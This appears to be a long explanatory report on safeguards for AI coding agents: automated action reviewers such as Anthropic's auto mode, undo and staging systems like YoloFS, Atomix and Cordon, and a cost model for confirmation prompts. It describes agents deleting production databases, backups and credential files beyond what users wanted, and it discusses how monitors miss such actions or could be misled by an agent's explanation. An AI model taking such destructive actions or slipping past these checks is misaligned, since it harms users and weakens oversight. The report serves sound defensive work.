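To see how auto mode performs in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

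Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, which already looked suspicious, so they don't measure how often sessions in general cause harm. They also don't show which mode is safer overall, because Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The flagged manual sessions would include 63 with serious unrequested harm, and the flagged auto mode sessions would include 72. Auto mode would come out worse overall if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. That could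 happen if, for instance, auto mode sessions run longer and so give the safety systems more to flag.

The two groups may also have been doing different work, since auto mode was not yet the default and people had chosen it. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck about leaving auto mode and verifying each call by hand when working on production infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake counts as severe, and auto mode will look safer than it is. It could also look safer if skilled users adopted it earlier. The result is consistent with the check preventing harm, but a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode would be much stronger evidence.

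### What users gain

Vorwerck reports that in auto mode Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning.

Whether this leads to more finished work is less certain. Anthropic reports that in teams and companies that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. But those people may already rely more on agents, or may switch to auto mode when they have a lot of code to write, and either would raise their output even if the check had no effect. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, so a 25% increase may not mean an equal increase in useful work.

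Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. It is now the default on every plan for people using recent versions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, unless they or their organization have chosen another mode. Anthropic still warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

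### Similar checks in other products

Other coding tools have comparable features, but they send different actions to the check and respond differently when an action fails it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describe the versions in Codex, Cursor and VS Code.

| Product | What the check reviews | What happens if it objects |
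|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands, web requests, outside services, files outside the project | The agent looks for a safer way |
| Codex | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use a restricted tool | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| Cursor | Commands, web requests and outside tools that the user hasn't pre-approved and the sandbox can't contain | The agent tries another approach, or the user gets a prompt |
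| VS Code | Each tool call, if the user turns the check on | The user gets a prompt |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated check reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. But because the check reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, it would normally not review the deletion of .env.old from a folder the agent is allowed to write to.

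OpenAI's reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, receives the agent's messages and relevant tool results. It can also look up information. In principle, it could find out who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it, though a persuasive explanation from the agent could also mislead it. It caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. The two companies used different test cases, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's check is better than Anthropic's.

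Cursor reports that about 7% of chats using its check are interrupted at least once. This rate measures convenience, not how many harmful actions get through.

### Whether a model can replace a fixed limit

When auto mode appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that protections relying on AI are non-deterministic, so nobody can be sure they will give the right answer every time. He prefers a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules.

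Willison was writing mainly about prompt injection, and his objection is weaker for faulty delegation, where nobody is trying to defeat the check. It still matters when the possible loss is severe. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, it has about an 84% chance of letting through at least one of ten. One is enough to lose a database that has no backup, whereas a credential without permission to delete the database would stop all ten.

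Trębacz and colleagues accept that their check "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". In exchange, it can take the user's request into account. A rule that lets an agent delete files in a folder treats scratch.tmp and .env.old alike, whereas a model can assess whether "tidy up" covers .env.old, which may hold passwords. Fixed limits also work only while people leave them in place. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

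Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic describes it as a substantial improvement for someone who would switch approvals off, and arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. By August, Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it had missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test and wanted more independent confirmation. He still favored running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

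Users can combine an automated check with fixed limits. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, so that the check handles only the exceptions. Engineers at Nuro use auto mode, but their settings forbid recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

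## Undo, staging and rollback

Automated checks, like people, let some harmful actions through. If the user can reverse those actions, they may spend a few minutes recovering a database instead of losing it.

### What reversing an action can achieve

Restoring a file from a copy puts everything back as it was, but apologizing for an email only partly undoes the mistake. Actions fall into four groups according to how much the user can recover.

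| Group | What undo achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable exactly | The earlier state comes back with nothing lost | An edit to a file that has a saved copy |
| Restorable at a cost | The earlier state comes back, but only after work, expense or delay | A database that staff rebuild from payment records |
| Only compensable | The action stands, but a second action offsets some or all of its effect | A charge that the seller refunds |
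| Final | Nothing takes the effect back | A password an outsider has seen, or a message someone has read |

The group an action belongs to also depends on the circumstances. A deleted .env.old can be restored exactly if the harness saved a copy. If it didn't, the user may have to get new credentials for the production system, which takes work and might not be possible.

The blogger miclchen lists four things to consider about undoing an action in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*: how long the chance to undo lasts, who sees the effect in the meantime, what else the action sets off, and how much money, effort or trust is lost in reversing it. Gmail, for example, lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds. After that, the sender can only follow up with a correction. Someone who posts in the wrong Slack channel can delete the message, but everyone online may already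 have read it. Withdrawing a job offer is technically easy but very damaging in practice.

### Snapshots, rollback, staging and compensating actions

A snapshot is a saved copy of data at one moment, and rollback means restoring the data to that state. For example, the harness can save a copy of a syllabus before an agent renumbers its pages. If the agent erases the text, the professor can roll the document back to the snapshot and recover everything except changes made since.

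Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real data until a person makes them permanent by committing them. In one of miclchen's examples, an agent drafts replies to eight job candidates, and a person reviews the drafts before any are sent. The candidates see a mistake only if the reviewer misses it, whereas with a snapshot alone, the mistake would take effect immediately and last until someone rolled it back.

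A compensating action offsets something that has already happened and can't be erased. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel for a trip but fails to get a car. Their software logs every tool call. If retries and alternatives both fail, it cancels the bookings in reverse order. To cancel the flight, it has to know which tool reverses a booking and find the confirmation number in the airline's original reply. Developers can supply this information; otherwise, a language model tries to work it out.

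If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Most email tools cannot recall a message, so RAC would treat a sent email as having nothing to undo.

### How YoloFS makes file changes reversible

Because the text of a command often doesn't show which files it will change, Zhong and colleagues built undo into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that carries out every read and write. They presented their system, YoloFS, at the 2026 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles. If an agent used it while tidying the messy folder, it would work like this:

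1. The agent runs its delete command. YoloFS notes in a journal that the three files are gone and hides them from the agent, but it leaves the real files alone. If the agent edited a file instead, YoloFS would make a copy and change only the copy.
2. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the agent sees something it didn't intend, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The journal keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them and the user can inspect them.
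4. At the end of the session, the user sees the combined changes and decides whether to commit them to the real folder, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit anything itself.

Undo doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, because the agent may already have passed it on. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user when a command tries to open certain files, such as a login key in the user's home directory. The prompt shows the file and the operation, and the command waits for an answer. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS refuses access. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that file or folder and change the rule at any time.

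In the folder example, YoloFS would give the user a second chance to save .env.old, but the user could still miss it. An agent that considered the file clutter would see nothing wrong with the deletion in the summary, so the user would have to spot the name in the list of changes before committing them. In the setup the researchers tested, YoloFS also allowed all access inside the project, so the agent could read the passwords in .env.old without a prompt unless the user had set a stricter rule.

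### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would use undo by giving 11 tasks to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6. In each task, a routine command had hidden destructive effects. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. One command was supposed to format the code but also deleted documentation. Another built a package and then deleted the source code. Some destructive steps were in a readable script, while others were several scripts deep or inside a compiled program. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

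Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. For instance, after running a code checker, it saw that two files had disappeared, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and went back to the previous snapshot.

In the remaining three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script had copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal. An installer had overwritten two settings files, one of them named .env, and Claude judged the new contents safe. The originals still existed, so a user could have rejected these changes, but no user reviewed them in the test. The review before a commit is another request for approval, and people often approve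 things they should reject. But a list of deleted files is much easier to judge than a command that runs a script.

The agent did best when a side effect clearly didn't fit the task. Agents would probably correct themselves less often after faulty instructions, because the damage tends to look like part of the task.

Zhong and colleagues also gave agents 112 routine tasks, such as copying, moving or deleting a file, to see how often the safeguards interrupted ordinary work.

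| Setup | Tasks completed | Interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over Claude Code alone came from tasks inside the project folder, where YoloFS never prompted and Claude Code averaged 0.8 prompts per task. The count includes only interactions the agent needed to continue, not the final review, so the table overstates how much attention YoloFS saves users. Codex needed no more interactions than YoloFS because its sandbox lets it write freely inside the project, but its changes take effect immediately.

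YoloFS adds little delay. When reading and writing a 1 GB file, its speed was within 2% of that of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. Snapshots add little overhead because each one only adds a marker to the journal, and YoloFS copies a file only when a later command changes it. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, and it can't reverse anything outside the filesystem, such as an email or a change to a remote database.

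### Delaying actions on outside services

An agent can't take a snapshot of a bank or an airline, but software between the agent and the service can hold some actions back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles each action according to whether it is reversible. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, though the hotel may charge a fee. It queues the email and tells the agent that the email is waiting. If every step succeeds, the system sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

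The agent needs to be told that the email is only queued. As miclchen points out, an agent that treats a queued message as sent may send a follow-up that refers to it, which would confuse someone who never received the original. Holding messages for review also delays urgent ones and takes up the reviewer's time. By miclchen's rough estimate, reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes.

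To test the queue, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a workflow failed or was cancelled, so its email should not have been sent. Atomix held back all 500 emails. A system using only compensating actions let 400 through because it had no way to recall them. A system that returned to a checkpoint and repeated the steps let 200 through. Two other established methods also stopped every email but needed more custom code for each tool. In 500 matching trials where the email should have been sent, Atomix sent it every time.

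These results depend on developers describing each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 60% of the unwanted emails went out. Developers must also supply a working way to cancel each reversible action. If a task includes two irreversible actions, Atomix must release one before the other, so the second can still fail after the first has taken effect.

Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from technical faults. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 of 30 customer service tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the steps worked in 16, and the other methods worked in at most two.

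Atomix does not check whether an email should be sent. If a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" and the agent picks the wrong one of two matches, every step succeeds and Atomix sends the email. Developers can add a final check by a person or a model before the email goes out, and that check would have to catch the mistake.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) build such a check into their system, *Cordon*, which stages changes to local files, queues outside actions, and records which results the agent used to produce each change or action. It then tests the whole set against its rules before anything takes effect. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon can hold back the message because it has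 recorded that the content came from the logs.

The researchers tested 45 workflows covering five kinds of risk. With no protection, a harmful action took effect in all 45. Nine existing kinds of defense, each tried on five workflows, together stopped 14 harmful actions beforehand and detected another five only afterward. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers chose risks that Cordon's rules were designed to address, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle other mistakes.

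One of the five risks, a cleanup that deletes too many files, closely resembles faulty delegation. The command stays inside a folder that the agent is allowed to change, so a sandbox would allow it. Cordon stages the deletions, finds more than its rules permit, and discards the staged deletions. The same rule would not save .env.old, because in that case the agent deletes only three files.

Tasks took an average of 31 seconds with Cordon under a policy of approving every request, including the wait for approval, compared with 26 seconds without Cordon. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon guarantees rollback only for local changes that pass through it. Once it has released a message or payment, it can only keep a record that helps someone compensate for the mistake.

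### Undo in cloud repair

Undo can also help an agent finish its task, because the agent can try a solution that might fail. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use it in a group of agents that repair cloud systems, the networks of machines behind online services. STRATUS measures how badly a system is doing with a severity score:

severity = (w1 × active alerts) + (w2 × broken service commitments) + (w3 × unhealthy machines)

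The weights w1, w2 and w3 determine how much each problem counts. Before attempting a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, it reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

STRATUS waits until the end of the attempt to decide whether to undo it, because a good repair can temporarily make things worse. In one example from the paper, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before bringing it down to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the state that scored 15. Since it keeps only attempts that end no worse than they began, the score between attempts can never exceed its starting value.

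That guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To satisfy the first, STRATUS refuses any action it can't reverse or substitutes one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a repair affects data inside an application or services outside the system.

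They tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Extra attempts helped little unless STRATUS first reversed the failed ones. The researchers attribute this to each failed repair leaving the system in a worse state and harder to fix. The test was small, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they might succeed more often on the first attempt and gain less from undo. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in this area, notes that evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

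Cloud repair suits this approach because software can measure much of a system's health. There is no comparable measure of how tidy a folder is or how tactful an email is, so a person usually has to decide whether to keep the agent's work. Even a cloud repair could clear every alert and still change data somebody needs.

### Why undo fails

People may not notice a mistake until it is too late to undo. Some users in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected discovered the harm only later or not at all. Deleted code is easy to overlook because any errors it caused disappear with it. A thirty-second window to cancel an email is long enough if the sender immediately spots a wrong address, but not if an agent sends the email overnight.

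A backup is also of little use if the agent can delete it too. One token was enough to delete PocketOS's database and make its recent backups appear lost. Git has a similar weakness, because it keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite. Programmers also set Git to ignore certain files, often those containing passwords, so it may never have saved .env.old. A copy is safer where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

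Even when the history survives, restoring it may not bring everything back. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon by making an agent's work go wrong in five scripted ways, then trying to reverse the damage and continue. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences from the folder's original state, largely because it doesn't remove new files that Git isn't tracking, and work could not continue in any of the 15 trials. Resetting the project and also deleting those files worked in 12 trials but failed to restore file permissions in the other three. Cordon's rollback worked in all 15.

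Undoing a change becomes harder once other work depends on it. Suppose an agent corrupts a price list on Monday, and staff add 50 new prices before anyone notices on Thursday. Restoring Monday morning's copy would remove their work along with the agent's mistake, so someone has to combine the two versions by hand. RAC deals with part of this problem by reversing dependent steps before the steps they rely on. But it works from a log of the agent's tool calls, which doesn't include the prices staff added.

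Restoring the data also can't reverse what people have already done in response to the error. A customer who saw the wrong price may have placed an order, and a candidate who received a mistaken job offer may have resigned from another job. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that even a reversible action is visible to outside services as soon as it happens. By the time Atomix cancels a hotel booking, for example, the hotel may have turned another guest away.

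Compensating actions can go wrong too. If an agent requests a refund and the confirmation never arrives, the refund may already have gone through, and a second request might pay it twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested missing confirmations in tasks such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing and the software simply repeated the request, they recovered in 21% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Across all trials, 58% ended with a duplicate action, such as a second charge.

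The best remedy was to have every service recognize and ignore repeated requests. The models then recovered in 97% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Sah and colleagues didn't test what happens when a confirmation goes missing during an undo, but the same uncertainty would apply to a refund or cancellation.

### Undo from service providers and the law

Some forms of undo work without any setup by the user. Railway's new 48-hour delay on deletions helps even customers who keep no backups. Google Calendar lets users restore deleted events for 30 days, according to miclchen. A delay controlled by the provider is particularly useful against an agent's mistakes, as long as the agent has no command that skips it.

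Refunds for purchases often depend on the seller's policy, but some buyers have a legal right to cancel. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery. They don't have to give a reason, so it should make no difference whether the buyer or the buyer's agent made the mistake. The buyer may have to pay to return the goods. The right excludes some purchases, such as custom-made goods and hotel rooms for particular dates, so a user whose agent books the wrong weekend has to rely on the hotel's terms.

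The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers errors in automated transactions. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which can include an ordinary online shop as well as an AI agent. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the error's effect if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly report it and take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and they must not have used or benefited from what they received. A seller can't remove this protection through its terms of sale.

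Suppose someone orders printer cartridges and types 100 instead of 10, and the shop's website accepts the order without showing a summary. Section 10 would normally let the buyer cancel the purchase. It is much less likely to help a buyer who asked for 10 but whose own AI agent ordered 100, because it covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with the other side's program, and here the buyer's program made the error. A company that buys through an agent can't use Section 10, because it protects only individuals.

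If the shop shows a summary and the agent clicks past it, the shop has still given the buyer an opportunity to correct the order. The Act then leaves the matter to the contract and the general law of mistake, under which a seller who had no reason to suspect an error can often hold the buyer to the purchase. The buyer can avoid this by telling the agent to stop at the summary page and wait for approval.

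## Choosing safeguards for a particular action

Having an agent stop at a shop's summary page for approval makes sense when it is ordering 100 printer cartridges, but would be a nuisance for every carton of milk. Whether the stop is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is, how much of the loss the buyer could recover, and how often the person looking at the page would notice the problem. A short formula can combine these factors, much as the value of information helps an agent decide whether to ask a question.

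### When a prompt is worth showing

Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, and r the share of that loss that undo would recover. The value of r has to allow for late discovery. For example, if a backup restores everything, but people notice the mistake before the backup expires only 80% of the time, r is 80%. Without a prompt, the expected unrecoverable loss is p × (1 − r) × L.

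A prompt prevents only the part of this loss that the reviewer catches, so let d be the reviewer's catch rate. The prompt also takes up time worth c. And with probability q the reviewer rejects a good action, which wastes value V. A prompt therefore pays when

p × d × (1 − r) × L > c + (1 − p) × q × V

Suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds to answer and the reviewer's time is worth $90 an hour, so c is $0.50, and the reviewer never rejects a good action, so q is zero. At the average catch rate in Anthropic's test, 13.6%, the expected unrecoverable loss must exceed $3.68 for a prompt to be worth its cost. At the 5% rate testers achieved after 50 or more prompts, the threshold is $10.

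The table applies this to three actions. Its figures are illustrative.

| Action | p | L | r | Expected unrecoverable loss | Does a prompt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has snapshots | 2% | $100 | 99% | $0.02 | No |
| Sending an email outside the company | 1% | $500 | 0% | $5 | Only if the reviewer is fresh |
| Deleting a production database | 0.1% | $200,000 | 0% | $200 | Yes |

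Of the three actions, the file edit is the most likely to be a mistake but the least worth a prompt. For the database, a prompt saves far more than it costs but still leaves $173 to $190 of expected loss, because the reviewer misses so many mistakes. A backup that raises r to 99% reduces the expected loss to $2. People may well check a deletion this serious more carefully than the testers did, but they would have to catch 99% of the mistakes to match the backup. Once the backup exists, adding a prompt would save about 27 cents, roughly half of what the prompt costs.

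The same formula works for other safeguards. A rule that forbids an action is like a free prompt whose reviewer rejects everything, so d and q are both 1. Suppose the agent is forbidden to delete the database, and an engineer needs ten minutes, worth $15, to do it instead. The rule is better than letting the agent delete the database without a backup, where the expected loss is $200, but worse than letting it do so with a backup, where the expected loss is $2. An automated check takes none of the reviewer's time, so its threshold depends on its errors. If each wrongly blocked action wastes $2, the check is worth using once the expected loss exceeds about one cent at the error rates from Anthropic's March tests, or about $2 at the rates from the independent test with ambiguous requests.

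Wrong rejections also matter when choosing what a prompt should show. If each one again costs $2, Hossain and colleagues' results imply that the longer prompt with the linked statement of consequences is better than the short description once the expected unrecoverable loss exceeds about $1.75. The longer prompt would therefore suit the email but not the file edit. The real threshold is probably higher, because half of the requests in that experiment broke the rules, far more than most reviewers would see.

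The result is very sensitive to c. Twenty seconds covers reading the prompt but not getting back to other work. If the whole interruption takes two minutes, the thresholds rise from $3.68 to $22 and from $10 to $60, and a prompt is no longer justified for the email, even with a fresh reviewer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) finds a similar pattern for a robot choosing between making a repair and asking a person for help. If the penalty for asking is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong repair, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is right at least 82% of the time, and if the penalties are equal, it should never ask.

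Many developers use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends consulting a person whenever an action is irreversible, the agent's confidence is low, or the cost exceeds a set budget. Some of the resulting prompts aren't worth the interruption, such as one for an email that could cause mild embarrassment at worst. But the rule doesn't require anyone to estimate p, and it may not produce many prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. That would mean eight prompts per 1,000 actions on average, though an agent that mostly answers customers' emails would trigger far more.

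### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each prompt separately, but all prompts draw on the same person's attention. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags describe every unnecessary prompt as taking attention away from everything else that needs it. They also discuss taxing software for the attention it uses.

Suppose a reviewer who catches 17% of errors when fresh approves 50 outside emails and then a production deletion. Each email prompt prevents $0.85 of expected loss and takes $0.50 of the reviewer's time, a gain of $0.35. The 50 email prompts would therefore gain $17.50 if the reviewer stayed fresh throughout, and less otherwise. If they lowered the reviewer's catch rate for the deletion to 5%, the deletion prompt would prevent $10 of expected loss instead of $34. The email prompts would then leave the company at least $6.50 worse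 off overall, even though each looks worthwhile on its own.

Anthropic's test can't show how much of the fall from 17% to 5% comes from the prompts, but medical evidence gives some support to the idea that prompts compete for attention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a reminder. The number of patients the clinicians saw made no difference. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, each additional message per week cut the odds that health workers would remember a particular message's content by 41%. These studies measured whether people accepted a reminder or remembered a message, not whether they made the right decision.

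If reviewers become less reliable as they review more actions, asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and doesn't measure real people.

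Several agents can also compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for a missing fact, ask a shared supervisor, or carry on with other work. The paper proves that no method of ranking questions by considering each task separately is always best, because answering one agent keeps the others waiting. Its proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the method's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

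Another difficulty is that p and L are guesses. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one judged 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Errors in p can easily change the decision. If a production deletion is a mistake 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, the loss that remains with a backup rises from $2 to $20, and a prompt is worthwhile again.

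Averages can also hide rare, large losses. An r of 99% could mean that the company loses $2,000 of data after every mistaken deletion, or that it loses nothing 99 times and $200,000 the hundredth time. The formula gives the same answer for both, but a single $200,000 loss could close a small business. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore allows an agent to proceed only if the expected loss is low and the chance of a loss above a chosen size is also below a limit.

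Safeguards can also fail together. The 99% holds only if the backup survives whatever destroyed the database. If the agent's credentials also let it delete the backup, and it did so in one of every five mistaken deletions, r would fall to about 79% and the remaining loss would rise from $2 to about $42. This is why the PocketOS token was so dangerous. Ji and colleagues recommend safeguards in the model, the harness and the operating system because they consider none of these sufficient alone, but using all three adds little protection if a single fault can defeat them all.

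An instruction can be faulty because the user believes something false. A user who has forgotten what .env.old contains may name the file in an instruction to delete it, tell the agent when asked that nobody needs it, approve the deletion, and commit the staged changes. An automated check would probably accept the instruction as permission. All five safeguards would then depend on the same user's faulty memory. The file would survive only if someone else had forbidden its deletion or if a copy had been made automatically.

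Finally, the person weighing the costs may not be the one who suffers the loss. The PocketOS outage also disrupted the car rental companies that relied on its software. Suppose only $20,000 of a $200,000 loss falls on the company that runs the agent. Its expected loss would be $20 per deletion, so it might decline to pay $30 for a separate backup, even though the backup would cut the total expected loss by $198.

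### An order of choice

These results suggest starting with the safeguards that work even if nobody notices the mistake:

1. Remove any access the task doesn't need. This costs almost nothing in lost work, provided that someone knows what the task needs.
2. Make the remaining actions recoverable. Keep a copy that the agent can't delete, and hold messages and payments until the end of the task.
3. Have the agent ask about any target or limit that the instruction leaves open.
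4. Let an automated check review the routine actions that could still do harm.
5. Show a person only those actions whose remaining expected loss still justifies a prompt.
6. If too much risk remains even then, do the task without the agent.

Each safeguard a company adopts changes the value of the next, so the order in which it considers them affects which ones it chooses. A company that starts with confirmation prompts will find many of them worthwhile because nothing else protects it yet. Once it has backups, most of those prompts are no longer worth the attention they require.

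Software can carry out the later steps in a fixed order. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, someone has to maintain a long list of rules.

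### A household, a small firm, and a bank or hospital

Suppose a parent asks an agent to sort 15 years of family photos, there is a 0.5% chance that it deletes them, and the parent would pay $2,000 to get them back. The expected loss is $10. If a backup on an $80 external drive prevents 99% of that loss, the drive pays for itself after about eight such tasks, and it also protects the photos if the laptop breaks. The parent should unplug the drive before the agent starts so that the agent can't delete the backup too. Confirmation prompts are a poor substitute here because the parent may not understand a shell command, but they are reasonable for payments and messages to other people, which anyone can read and judge.

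A small firm usually has more to lose and nobody whose job is to manage permissions. The person who gives the instruction often also approves the actions, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. The firm would benefit most from a credential that works only on its test system and a backup under an account that the agent never uses. It should also practice restoring that backup, since otherwise its value for r is a guess. Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes a single object, such as a branch, but advise keeping a person involved when it changes settings that many services share. For emails to customers, the firm could review the day's drafts together, which should take less time than answering a prompt for each one.

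Banks and hospitals can afford specialist reviewers, but there can be too many decisions for them to review carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of a loan-servicing agent whose reviewer handles 300 proposals a day, some of them to freeze customers' accounts. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take 100 minutes. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, there are three mistakes a day, and a reviewer who catches between 5% and 13.6% of them would stop one every two to seven days. The book recommends correcting the earlier step at which the agent relied on something it had inferred about the customer. Lifting a freeze restores access to the account, but the customer's rent payment may already have failed, so the bank could also give customers notice before a freeze takes effect, where fraud rules allow.

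Undo is less useful in a hospital, because nobody can take back a drug a patient has swallowed. An agent that prepares prescriptions should therefore produce drafts that take effect only when a clinician signs them. Those drafts will compete for attention with the alerts clinicians already get. Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year, so the hospital could remove some of those repeats before adding more prompts. The timing of prompts also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

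Large organizations also have enough reviews to measure d with planted tests instead of assuming a value. This matters because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any visible failure.

### Who should set the defaults

Most people never do these calculations, so their protection depends largely on the default settings. The developer can estimate p from millions of sessions but doesn't know what a particular file is worth. The user may know the file's value but has seen few mistakes from which to estimate p. This is a reason to base defaults on something the software can check, such as whether a copy of the file exists.

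In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code, would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The choice now affects many people who don't write code. In Claude Code, administrators can turn auto mode off for their whole organization.

Default safeguards also have to protect people who later loosen them. Anthropic reported that when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. A default that depends on prompts protects users less as they turn the prompts off, whereas automatic snapshots would continue to protect them.

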